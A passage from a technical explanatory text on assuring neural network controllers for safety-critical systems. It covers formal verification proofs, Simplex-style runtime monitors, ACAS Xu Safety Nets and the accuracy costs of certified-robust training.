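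The main obstacle is proof size, because a proof that no counterexample exists may have to cover a huge number of cases, whereas a counterexample is always short. A method that always gave short proofs would settle the open question in computer science of whether NP equals coNP, and may well be impossible. Producing proofs also uses a lot of memory and requires some of the verifier's shortcuts to be switched off, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains. The best algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller on average and cut the time to check them by 30 to 88 per cent.

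VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. The case for requiring them is getting stronger. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, wrote Vibecheck over two months under the direction of two researchers, and the verifier came second in 2026 with no incorrect results. An assessor would struggle to judge a verifier by how it was written, but would not need to if it produced a checkable proof.

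### What a proof adds to a safety case

A verifier would catch the altered fuel network, whose weight of 20 the earlier tests missed. The engineer gives the tool two copies of the network with the same temperature, sets the thrust in the second copy 0.01 higher, and requires the flow to rise by no more than 0.05. The tool would return a counterexample for the altered network, such as the jump at a thrust of 0.80, and a proof for the original, because its flow can rise by at most 0.03. The competition's old format for requirements could not express a comparison between two copies, but the version introduced in 2026 can.

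A proof about a finished network provides the analytical evidence that Kurd and Kelly wanted for their criteria, without requiring readable rules or a special architecture. For the one claim it addresses, it can replace the billions of failure-free hours that statistical testing would need.

In a GSN diagram, a proof would appear as a circle under a goal such as "the fuel flow never jumps", and most of the remaining doubts would concern the rest of the argument. Someone still has to show that a rise of 0.05 is safe for the engine and that $X$ covers all the conditions of service. If the network keeps learning, the proof has to cover a whole region of weights, as SCANN's limits do.

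Most of these proofs also concern a single decision. The ACAS Xu requirements constrain each advisory, but whether two aircraft miss each other depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move. Some tools can include a model of the system under control. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, tools check whether a small network keeps a simulated drone stable, using a second network to model the drone's motion. The two leading tools settled all 80 questions, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. These proofs apply to a real drone only to the extent that the second network models its motion accurately.

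This approach suits controllers with a few inputs well, because engineers can usually write $X$ and $Y$ as ranges and inequalities. $X$ is harder to define for perception networks. For a network that detects pedestrians, $X$ should be the set of all images that show a pedestrian, and nobody has a formula for that set. The formula would have to include images of people in wheelchairs, carrying umbrellas or half hidden behind parked cars, and exclude images that show only posters or shop dummies.

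Researchers therefore verify narrower claims. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), these are deliberately called "properties" rather than "specifications". The most common is local robustness, which means that small changes to one photograph do not alter the network's answer. Each proof covers only one photograph and its near-copies, so even a thousand proofs would not cover a pedestrian who looks different from everything in those photographs.

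The perception benchmarks in VNN-COMP show how narrow the claims can be. In one based on YOLO, a well-known type of object detector, a network passes if at least one of its boxes still identifies the same object after slight noise, so it could pass while missing a second person in the picture. MetaRoom, which concerns indoor robots, tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves. The best tools solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements are on the scale of 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, much smaller than a robot's camera movement between one frame and the next.

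Another approach is to define the set of images with a second network, called a generator. In one benchmark, the generator draws the view from a car with a vehicle ahead, using five inputs: the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that vary the scene. Verification tools must then determine whether the network being checked can estimate the distance from the image to within a set error. The best tools answered 20 of the 21 questions. However, the proof covers only the scenes that the generator can draw, so if it never draws fog, the proof does not apply to fog. The safety case also needs evidence from data and testing that the generated images match what a real camera would see.

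ACAS Xu avoids this difficulty because its networks imitate a large lookup table that gives the intended advisory for each encounter. The table serves as a specification, and engineers can also use it to guard the network in flight.

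## Guarding a network with a table or monitor

If nobody can prove that a network's outputs are always safe, engineers can put a simpler component between the network and the machine to block unsafe outputs. The safety argument then covers the combination and relies mostly on the simpler component. Kurd and Kelly accepted monitors as a way to meet criterion G5, which forbids hazardous outputs.

### Safety bags and fallback controllers

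Part 7 of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2000) describes a "safety bag", an external monitor that runs on a separate computer and follows a separate specification. It continuously monitors the main computer to ensure that its actions are "safe, not necessarily correct". If the main computer is heading for a hazardous state, the monitor or the main computer must return the system to a safe state. The monitor's own hardware and software must meet the appropriate SIL.

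A safety bag for the small fuel network could enforce two rules: the flow must stay between 0.08 and 1, and it must not rise by more than 0.05 in a tenth of a second. These rules would block the altered network's jump from 1.0 to 1.3. A third rule, comparing the flow with the thrust demand, would be needed to catch the controller stuck at 0.4. A safety bag prevents only the hazards its rules cover, so it depends on the list of hazards as much as the earlier arguments did.

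The system also needs a safe state to return to. *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety*, from the training company Risknowlogy, gives the example of a chemical dosing pump, which the monitor can turn off. A monitor can't do this to an aircraft engine in flight, so it needs a second controller that can take over.

Lui Sha proposed such a design, now called the Simplex architecture, in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. An advanced controller normally runs the machine. A decision module monitors the system's state and, when necessary, switches control to a baseline controller, which Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) describe as simple and formally verified. The safety argument has to cover the baseline controller and the decision module but not the advanced controller, which can therefore be a network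 that nobody understands.

Some fighter aircraft already carry a system of this general kind, with a human pilot in place of the advanced controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it up.

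Hobbs and colleagues point out that such a guard is no harder to verify when the main controller is more complex, and that engineers need not verify it again when the main controller changes. That would suit the York researchers, who wanted networks to keep learning in service. Engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, because the more often the guard has to step in, the more chances it has to fail.

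### How a Safety Net works

The table that the ACAS Xu networks imitate would be an ideal fallback if it were smaller. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a horizontal table already reduced by a factor of about 180 still exceeds 2 GB and would need at least 4 GiB of memory on board. The latest versions of one GE Aerospace flight management computer have 512 MB.

A Safety Net keeps only the part of the table that the network gets wrong. Engineers build and use it in four steps:

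1. They take the table as the specification. It gives the right advisory at each point of a grid, where a point is one combination of values such as distance and direction.
2. They train a network on the whole table. Overfitting, which is normally a fault, is welcome here because the network only has to memorise the table.
3. They compare the network with the table at every grid point and store the table's advisory wherever the two disagree.
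4. In flight, a small program looks for the current situation among the stored entries. If it finds an entry, it uses that advisory. Otherwise it runs the network.

Write $T(g)$ for the table's advisory at grid point $g$, $N(g)$ for the network's, and $D$ for the set of points where they differ. The combined system gives

$$S(g) = \begin{cases} T(g) & \text{if } g \text{ is in } D \\ N(g) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

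Outside $D$, $N(g)$ equals $T(g)$ by definition, so $S(g) = T(g)$ at every grid point. This holds for any network, even an untrained one. A poor network only makes $D$ larger, and if the network were wrong at every grid point, $D$ would be the entire table.

If the network learns in service, the stored list is out of date after the first update. A Safety Net therefore requires a frozen network, whereas a safety bag does not.

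### The original study

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, introduced the method with boxes instead of single points. The corners of each box are neighbouring points on the table's grid. A box passes if every advisory the network can give inside it matches one the table gives at some corner. Boxes that fail go into the safety net.

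To keep the work manageable, they considered only aircraft with no vertical separation and fixed the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second. This left three inputs (the distance and two angles) and 304,000 boxes. They first used DeepPoly, which calculates bounds like those described earlier and returns either "holds" or "unknown". DeepPoly took about 15 minutes per network. Two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then needed 48 to 63 hours for the boxes where DeepPoly had returned "unknown". These boxes were in the regions where the system orders a turn to avoid the other aircraft.

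If both speeds can vary, the space has 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many as with fixed speeds. At the same pace, the exact solvers would need at least eight months for each network. Damour and colleagues defended the fixed speeds as the worst case most of the time, but a safety case would also have to cover the times when they are not.

The two best networks agreed with the table 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of the time. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* gives their sizes as roughly 122 and 218 MB, with 162 and 39 kB of stored table entries. The network sizes are hard to reconcile with the design. A network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, as in the first case, has about 13,000 weights and biases, which take up 53 kB, so 122 MB would hold about 2,300 such networks. An earlier set of 45 networks for the same task needed only about 3 MB in total, according to *Safety Verification of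 Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020).

### The German Aerospace Center's study

In August 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center reported a broader test in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They used two simplified, open-source systems, HCAS for horizontal turns and VCAS for climbs and descents, and checked every grid point individually.

They trained 120 versions of each network, five times each. The versions had two to seven hidden layers, 25 to 200 neurons per layer, and one of three activation functions: ReLU, LeakyReLU (which has a slight slope below zero instead of going flat) or GELU (a smooth curve of similar shape). Some learned the table's score for every advisory, and others learned only which advisory was best. Learning only the best advisory worked much better, particularly in small networks, where it typically left at least ten times fewer points to store.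 Three to five layers of 50 to 100 neurons were enough, and ReLU did best.

For comparison, the last row of the table below gives the calculated space needed to store the best advisory for every grid point, at one byte each and without a network.

| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
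| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored entries | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Both Safety Nets fit in 512 MB. They are about 860 and 18 times smaller than the ACAS Xu table, which needs 4 GiB. On an ordinary desktop processor, they produce an advisory in less than 50 microseconds, and the system needs only one per second.

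That comparison overstates the method's memory savings. The larger table holds a score for every advisory and covers many combinations of speeds, whereas HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second. A Safety Net needs only the best advisory at each point, and the plain list provides that in less space than either Safety Net, so the network saves no memory for these simplified systems. The researchers estimate that storing the errors more compactly would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, making it smaller than the plain list.

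Compression would be more useful at full scale. The researchers estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification has about 1.2 billion states for each part of the table that one network covers. Even at one byte per state, each part would need about 1.2 GB, more than twice the memory of the GE computer. Whether a Safety Net would fit depends on how many errors a network makes on such a table, which nobody has measured. The researchers present their sizes only as a demonstration and expect a production system to be considerably larger.

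### The argument in GSN form

Damour and colleagues wrote an assurance case of 120 elements for their system. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, later organised the argument into reusable patterns for aviation's machine learning standard, which was still a draft. Its core can be set out with the GSN symbols introduced earlier:

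| GSN element | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | The controller's advisories are acceptably safe throughout the operational domain | Goals A, B and C |
| Context | The operational domain, and the standardised table | |
| Strategy | Argue that the table is safe and that the controller does what the table would do | |
| Goal A | The table's advisories are acceptably safe | Records of standardisation; simulated encounters |
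| Goal B | The controller gives the table's advisory at every grid point | Comparison at every point; conventional evidence for the program that looks up stored entries |
| Goal C | The controller's advisories between grid points are acceptably safe | Proofs about boxes, or other analysis |

None of these goals concerns how well the network learned. Errors from bad training data or an unlucky training run would appear in the comparison and only increase memory use. EASA's objectives include providing evidence that a network generalises to new inputs, but the grid points contain no new inputs.

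Goal B is the strongest part because its evidence is a finite comparison that an assessor can repeat. However, it depends on the flight computer reproducing the network's answers. Where two advisories have almost equal scores, rounding on a different chip could change which one is chosen, and the stored list would not include that point. Engineers could rule this out by rerunning the whole comparison on the flight hardware.

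Damour and colleagues included in their argument the defeater that agreement with the standardised table might not be enough to show conformity. They answered it with simulations comparing how the two controllers behave in whole encounters. They also judged that proving ten separate properties of the ACAS Xu networks, as Reluplex had done, was insufficient because nobody had linked those properties to the avoidance standard.

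### Between the grid points

Real aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point, so the original table-based systems interpolate between the scores of neighbouring points, weighting each by how close it is. The German Safety Nets no longer have the scores, so they use the advisory of the nearest grid point.

The two methods can disagree. Take two neighbouring distances from the HCAS grid, with invented scores where higher is better:

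| Distance | Score for "turn left" | Score for "clear of conflict" |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 feet | 6 | 2 |
| 7,000 feet | 4 | 5 |

At 6,200 feet, which is 60 per cent of the way from the first point to the second, interpolation gives 4.8 for the turn and 3.8 for "clear of conflict", so the system orders a turn. Rounding uses the values at 7,000 feet, where the best advisory is "clear of conflict". The rounded system therefore omits the turn from 6,000 to 6,600 feet, although the Safety Net matches the table exactly at both grid points.

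Rounding affects the angles too. The grid lines for direction are 9 degrees apart, so an aircraft 11,000 feet away could be about 860 feet to one side of the position the system uses. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* warns that the wrong interpolation scheme can cause collisions.

The original study's boxes cover every position between the grid points, but they guarantee less about each position. If the table gives "weak left" at some corners of a box and "strong left" at others, the network may give either advisory anywhere in the box, even at a corner where the table gives the other. In 87 per cent of the boxes, all the corners have the same advisory, so the network must give that advisory throughout the box. The remaining boxes lie on the boundaries between advisories. The German researchers have not yet extended their guarantee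 to the continuous space, which they leave for future work.

A proof about whole encounters would address collisions directly. Julian and Kochenderfer attempted one in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), which introduced HCAS and VCAS. They used verification tools to bound the networks' outputs, then calculated every way an encounter could develop if the aircraft's movements stayed within set limits. They showed that both the horizontal and vertical networks could be proved safe within those limits. When they relaxed the limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters. A similar proof for a Safety Net would support Goal C, but it would have to include the stored entries and the rounding.

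### When the table is wrong or missing

A Safety Net reproduces the table's mistakes along with its good advice. The ACAS tables come from an optimisation over a mathematical model of how aircraft move and respond. If the model leaves out a manoeuvre that real pilots make, the table may give bad advice for it, and the comparison with the table will still show perfect agreement. HCAS's perfect score also supports no claim about faster aircraft, because HCAS covers a single speed of about 118 knots, while the standards cover speeds from 0 to 600 knots.

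Most problems that need a network have no table to start from. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour value, can take $256^{3072}$ forms, a number with about 7,400 digits, so nobody could list the right answer for each. Where a complete table exists, as in collision avoidance, the network only saves memory.

Written rules can sometimes take the place of a table. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) describes a final layer that corrects the network's answer whenever it breaks a stated safety constraint. The layer guaranteed that all 45 ACAS Xu networks met whichever of ten constraints applied to them. It does not correct wrong advisories in the many situations that no constraint covers.

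### What a monitor has to detect

Without a table, the guard has to detect danger early from the state of the machine. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that are allowed now from states that can remain allowed. In their example, a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

A monitor must therefore switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. For the car, the backup is to brake hard. At speed $v$, with a delay $t$ before the brakes act and a deceleration $a$, the car needs a distance of

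$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 45 metres per second (about 100 miles per hour), with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 131 metres to stop. A monitor that brakes at that distance from the wall prevents the crash, whatever the network outputs, while one that checks only whether the car has reached the wall acts too late.

The calculation depends on an accurate model of the car. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the car needs 258 metres to stop. If the monitor still intervenes only 131 metres from the wall, the car hits it at about 70 miles per hour. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system differs significantly from it. One remedy is to include the uncertainty in the model, for instance by always assuming a wet road, so that the monitor intervenes sooner.

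Damage to the machine causes the same difficulty. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha explain that a physical failure can change how a system responds, so a Simplex design proved for the undamaged system may no longer work. Their version adds a monitor for this uncertainty and a more robust backup controller. A jet engine that has just lost blade material, the emergency that Kurd and colleagues worried about, would test such a design.

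Proving the backup controller safe in advance can also be difficult. Mehmood and colleagues (2021) proposed a variant of Simplex that does not need this proof. The backup controller supplies a sequence of future commands, and the decision module checks at run time whether following it would keep the system safe. The module stores a sequence that passes and falls back on it if a later one fails. The safety argument therefore depends more on the decision module and its model of the machine.

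### The monitor's own errors

A monitor can miss a dangerous command, so confidence in the network still matters. If the network issues one dangerous command every 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of them, one gets through about every million hours, provided that the two fail independently. To reduce that to one every billion hours with the same network, the monitor can miss only one in a million. If the network issued one every 100,000 hours instead, the monitor could miss one in 10,000 and still meet that target.

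Shared causes of failure can invalidate this calculation. Suppose that one in every 100 dangerous commands comes from a faulty sensor that the monitor also uses, and that the fault prevents the monitor from detecting those commands. Dangerous commands then get through at least once in 100,000 hours, however good the monitor is otherwise. Risknowlogy lists other ways a monitor can lose independence, such as sharing a clock or a software library with the controller. It also warns against monitors that detect a problem but cannot override the controller.

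The switching logic needs its own evidence for the same reason. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) requires this logic to be verified and to guarantee that the system never enters an unsafe state. The argument should also cover false alarms, because switching can itself be hazardous. In the earlier example of a fuel controller that handed over to a table, each switch changed the flow by 15 per cent of full scale.

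Monitors work best where a simple measurement reveals the danger, such as the distance to a wall or the height above the ground. When a camera network misses a pedestrian, its output looks the same as a correct report of an empty road, so a monitor that receives only this output cannot detect the error. It needs another source of information, such as radar. The safety case must then show how often the camera and the radar miss the same person.

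## What verifiability costs in performance

A constraint that makes a safety argument possible can also reduce the network's performance. Kurd and Kelly raised this problem alongside their safety criteria in 2003. Their example was the ban on in-service learning described earlier, which keeps the safety argument valid but prevents a controller from adapting as the engine wears.

They were concerned with two kinds of performance, generalisation and adaptability. Later work shows that verifiability can also restrict what a network is used for and how much computing it needs. It helps to keep four costs apart, because a constraint can be expensive in one sense and free in another:

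- Accuracy: the network makes more mistakes, or larger ones, than an unconstrained network would.
- Adaptability: the network cannot adjust when the engine or its surroundings change.
- Range of tasks: some problems need a kind of network that nobody can yet constrain or verify.
- Computing and memory: training, proving or running the network takes more time, hardware or storage.

There is little evidence about how much verifiability reduces adaptability, because nearly all the published measurements concern image classifiers that stop learning before testing. In the earlier two-rule fuel controller, the limits on learning caused no error until the correct flow at half thrust passed 45 per cent, after which every further point of drift became a permanent error. Estimating how often a real engine would drift that far requires engine data.

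The range of tasks these networks can handle is growing. Attention layers are still an obstacle because their steepness has no upper limit, but designers can sometimes do without them. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead mixes information between parts of an image by shifting some of the network's internal values one position horizontally or vertically, which cannot amplify a change in the input. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) extends steepness limits to networks that label every pixel of an image, which a car can use to find the edge of the road.

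Accuracy has received by far the most study.

### When a limit on steepness costs accuracy

Suppose the correct output of a controller rises from 0 to 1 while its input rises from 0.45 to 0.55, a slope of 10. The safety argument, however, needs a network whose slope never exceeds 2. Over an input width of 0.1, that network's output can rise by only 0.2, so it misses 0.8 of the rise. The best it can do is to split the shortfall between the two ends, giving 0.4 where the right answer is 0 and 0.6 where it is 1. For a rise of height $h$ over a width $w$, with a slope limit of $L$,

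$$\text{worst error} \ \ge\ \frac{h - Lw}{2} = \frac{1 - 2 \times 0.1}{2} = 0.4$$

More data or more neurons would not reduce this error. Raising the limit to 10 would remove it, and it would not occur with a target that never rose faster than 2. The error may also be harmless, or even desirable if the target itself is dangerous, as it would be if a slope above 2 pushed the engine into surge.

Now suppose the output only decides whether a valve opens, and the valve opens when the output is above 0.5. The restricted network crosses 0.5 at an input of 0.5, as the target does. It makes the same decision as the target for every input, although its output is wrong by as much as 0.4.

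Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that steepness limits do not restrict classifiers, because dividing all the scores of a network with Lipschitz constant $L$ by $L$ gives a network with a constant of 1 and the same highest-scoring class for every input. To show that such networks can learn complicated boundaries, they trained one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with the labels randomised, and it memorised 99.96 per cent of the labels. They accept that a limit of 1 does restrict networks that predict a quantity, such as a fuel flow.

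Dividing the scores leaves accuracy unchanged but doesn't make the decisions more robust. At an input of 0.52, the original target gives 0.7, which is 0.2 above the threshold. Its slope is 10, so the decision is safe against input changes smaller than $0.2 / 10 = 0.02$. The restricted network gives 0.54, which is only 0.04 above the threshold, but its slope is 2, so the safe range is still $0.04 / 2 = 0.02$. As Brau and colleagues point out, every network built from standard layers other than attention has some Lipschitz constant. The loss of accuracy comes from training for margins that are large relative to that constant.

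### Interval-bound training

Certified training lowers an upper bound on the error over every permitted variation of an example, whereas ordinary training lowers the error on the example itself. This lets a verifier later prove more about the network. The usual way to calculate the bound is the interval arithmetic described earlier. If each colour value in a photograph may change by up to 2/255, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on the score for the right class and an upper bound on the score for each of the others. The training program then adjusts the weights as if the network had produced those scores.

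Training with interval bounds changes which networks the optimiser finds. Suppose two neurons compute $3x$ and $2x$ for a positive input $x$, and the output subtracts the second from the first, giving $x$. If $x$ can vary by 0.01, so can the output. Interval arithmetic treats the neurons as independent, so it adds 0.03 and 0.02 and gives a bound of 0.05. A network that computes the same output through one neuron with a weight of 1 has an exact bound of 0.01. Interval training favours this simpler network, which is also easier to verify, but it penalises any function that depends on large weights cancelling each other.

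Training with tighter bounds has consistently produced worse networks, even though tighter bounds would seem to solve this problem. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report two earlier findings that help explain why. Mao and colleagues found that interval training produces networks whose interval bounds are close to the truth, while training with other bounds does not. Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter bounds make the training problem discontinuous and harder to solve.

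The discontinuity can come from the straight lines that tighter methods use to bound each ReLU. Besides the upper line described earlier, these methods need a lower one. They commonly use the flat line at zero if the neuron's range extends further below zero than above it, and the sloping line $s$ otherwise. A range from −1 to 0.99 therefore gets the flat line and a lower bound of 0, while a range from −1 to 1.01 gets the sloping line and a lower bound of −1. Training adjusts weights in small steps, so it works poorly when a tiny change in a weight moves a bound this far. Interval bounds are looser but change smoothly.

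Intervals alone restrict the network too much, so the leading methods mix two scores:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{interval}}$$

The program computes the attack score by searching for the most damaging permitted variation and measuring the error there. The search can miss the worst case, so this score is too optimistic, whereas the interval score is too pessimistic. The weight $\alpha$ can be very small. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) used 0.004 for changes of up to 2/255 and 0.5 for changes of up to 8/255. Neither score is a guarantee; only checking the finished network with a verifier can provide one.

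De Palma and Melis and colleagues both train the new network to imitate a "teacher", a network trained only against attacks. In the version by Melis and colleagues, the new network is given an attacked image and trained to match the teacher's output on the clean one. If the teacher rates an image 80 per cent cat and 20 per cent dog, the best gap between the new network's raw scores for cat and dog is $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. A plain label of "cat" would reward ever larger gaps, which Melis and colleagues think makes training less smooth.

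### The accuracy of provable networks

The table compares these teachers with the provable networks that learned from them. "Attacked" is the percentage of test images that a network still classified correctly after AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. "Proved" is the percentage for which a verifier proved the answer correct under every permitted change. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in 10 classes, TinyImageNet contains somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes, and ImageNet64 contains shrunken photographs in 1,000 classes. The last row comes from De Palma, and the other rows come from Melis and colleagues.

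| Images | Largest change to each value | Teacher: normal | Teacher: attacked | Provable: normal | Provable: attacked | Provable: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.4 | 93.8 | 98.9 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.7 | 72.4 | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.6 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.8 | 33.2 | 40.1 | 31.1 | 28.2 |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | 40.3 | 25.3 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 14.0 |

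On CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, the provable network misclassifies 20.8 per cent of normal images, against 11.3 per cent for its teacher. It also does worse than its teacher under attack, so its only advantage is the proof. A stronger attack might reduce the teacher's 72.4 per cent to any lower figure, whereas no attack within the stated limits can reduce the provable network's 65.1 per cent. For the teachers trained by Melis and colleagues, the verifier certified none of the first ten images in any row, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each image.

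Part of the accuracy loss comes from robustness rather than provability. The CIFAR-10 teacher's normal accuracy is 15 points lower at a permitted change of 8/255 than at 2/255, although neither version is provable. Making the network provable at 8/255 lowers accuracy by another 20 points. On MNIST, the permitted change is almost ten times as large, yet provability lowers accuracy by half a point. MNIST digits are mostly pure black and white, so a 3 still looks different from an 8 even when every pixel value changes by 0.3.

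SortNet, a different kind of network that limits steepness by design, does better at 8/255 than the networks in the table. It classifies 54.8 per cent of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly, with 40.4 per cent proved. At 2/255 it does much worse than they do, with 56.9 per cent proved.

Steepness limits also allow certificates for full-sized ImageNet photographs. Hu and colleagues' largest network, with two billion parameters, classifies 57.0 per cent correctly and certifies 41.2 per cent. Unrestricted networks passed 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet years ago. The certificates cover changes with a Euclidean length of up to 36/255, so the figures are not comparable with those in the table. On a CIFAR-10 image, that length would allow one colour value to change by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values to change by about two thirds of a step each. A limit of 2/255 on each value allows every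 value to change by up to two steps.

### Limits that better training cannot remove

If a ReLU network with one input $x$ and one hidden layer computes $|x|$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives an output range at least twice as wide as the true range, whatever the network's weights. As $x$ increases from −1 to 1, the output falls by 1 and then rises by 1, for a total change of 2. Each hidden neuron either only rises or only falls, so it contributes at most the width of its interval multiplied by the size of its output weight to this total. Interval arithmetic adds these products to get the width of the output range, which is therefore at least 2, while the true width is 1.

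Another layer can help by cutting off the excess. The network

$$y = 1 - \max\big(0,\ 1 - \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)\big)$$

has the same output, and interval arithmetic now gives the exact range, from 0 to 1. But for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 it still gives 0 to 1, when the output never exceeds 0.5. This limit belongs to the method of calculating bounds, and a verifier can get round it by splitting the inputs, as described earlier. De Palma notes that training with tighter bounds allows networks to represent more functions, and that researchers are working on the training difficulties.

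Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, describe a limit that would apply to every classifier and every verifier. Some inputs have no certain label. Their example is a photograph that looks like a cat but could show a dog from behind. If 60 per cent of such photographs show cats, the best possible classifier answers "cat" and is wrong 40 per cent of the time. The average of this unavoidable error over all inputs is called the Bayes error:

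$$\beta = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \max_k\, p(k \mid x)\Big]$$

Here $p(k \mid x)$ is the probability that input $x$ belongs to class $k$.

Requiring robustness can add unavoidable errors even when every label is certain. Suppose class A fills the line from 0 to 1 and class B fills it from 1 to 2, with all positions equally likely. A classifier that switches at 1 is always right. Suppose its answer must also stay right when an input moves by up to 0.1. Inputs between 0.9 and 1.1 then fail, because a small move can take them across the boundary. Moving the boundary doesn't help, because the inputs robustly classified as A must always be at least 0.2 away from those robustly classified as B. No classifier can therefore be both correct and robust on more than 90 per cent of inputs. If the classes had a gap of 0.2 between them, a classifier could meet the requirement on every input.

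Zhang and Sun prove that requiring robustness has the same effect as averaging the class probabilities over each input's neighbourhood, and that this averaging never lowers the Bayes error. They then calculate upper limits on robust accuracy for particular datasets. For Moons, an artificial dataset with a known formula, the limit is 85.7 per cent, and a trained network reached 84.2 per cent. For CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, the limit is 67.5 per cent. The best result they knew of was 62.8 per cent, and the table includes a higher one of 65.1 per cent.

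The CIFAR-10 ceiling is much less certain than the theorem. The true distribution of the images is unknown, so Zhang and Sun estimated it with a method that spreads each known example over its surroundings. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, 50,000 training images are very few, and the spreading can make classes appear to overlap. The table also casts doubt on the ceiling, which should apply to a network's true robustness, whether or not anyone can prove it, because 72.4 per cent of images survived the attacks on the teacher. Either a stronger attack would break about another 5 per cent of images, or the ceiling is too low.

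The main dispute is whether the classes overlap. Béthune and colleagues cite studies that found the CIFAR-10 classes separable, in which case some classifier could be right every time. Zhang and Sun reply that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, and that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. This is good evidence that some error is unavoidable, but their own estimate of the ordinary Bayes error for CIFAR-10 is at most 5.2 per cent. Getting from there to a loss of 32.5 per cent requires many photographs of different things to lie within a few brightness steps of each other, and disagreement between annotators does not show that they do.

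A weaker requirement could raise the limit on achievable accuracy. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers networks whose answer need only stay right for most of the permitted changes. The unavoidable error is then at least as large as under a strict requirement over a much smaller neighbourhood. Such a requirement could be enough for a safety case about random sensor noise, but not for one about deliberate tampering, because an attacker would look for the changes that produce wrong answers.

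### Losses that come from the training method

Béthune and colleagues blame much of the poor reputation of steepness-limited networks on one setting. The usual training score for a network that chooses between two classes is

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau m}}$$

where $m$ is the margin by which the network is right and $\tau$ is a number called the temperature, which most software sets to 1. An ordinary network can make its margins as large as it likes. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can't, because an input at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary has a margin of at most 0.1. At a temperature of 1, that correct answer scores 0.64, barely better than the 0.69 for an input on the boundary itself. Training then has little reason to get such inputs right, and gains more by widening the margins of easy ones. At a temperature of 50, the same answer scores 0.007.

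With the temperature adjusted, a small steepness-limited network reached 88.2 per cent accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images, about the same as the teacher's 88.7 per cent at 2/255. But at high temperatures the margins are small, so the certificates are too. Béthune and colleagues say that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness remains, and that the temperature sets the balance between them. The work on labelling pixels also uses a high temperature for the best accuracy and a lower one for certificates large enough to be useful.

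Average scores can hide a danger of the low temperature setting. Béthune and colleagues trained a network on artificial data in which each class had a large cluster containing 90 per cent of its examples and a small cluster containing the rest. At low temperatures, the network treated the small clusters as noise and ignored them. If the small cluster were engine readings taken in icing, the network would have larger certified margins on most inputs but be wrong in the icing conditions that matter to a hazard analysis.

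A shortage of data also accounts for some of the loss. Hu and colleagues trained the same network of 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10 with and without extra images made by an image generator:

| Training images | Normal | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| With generated images | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |

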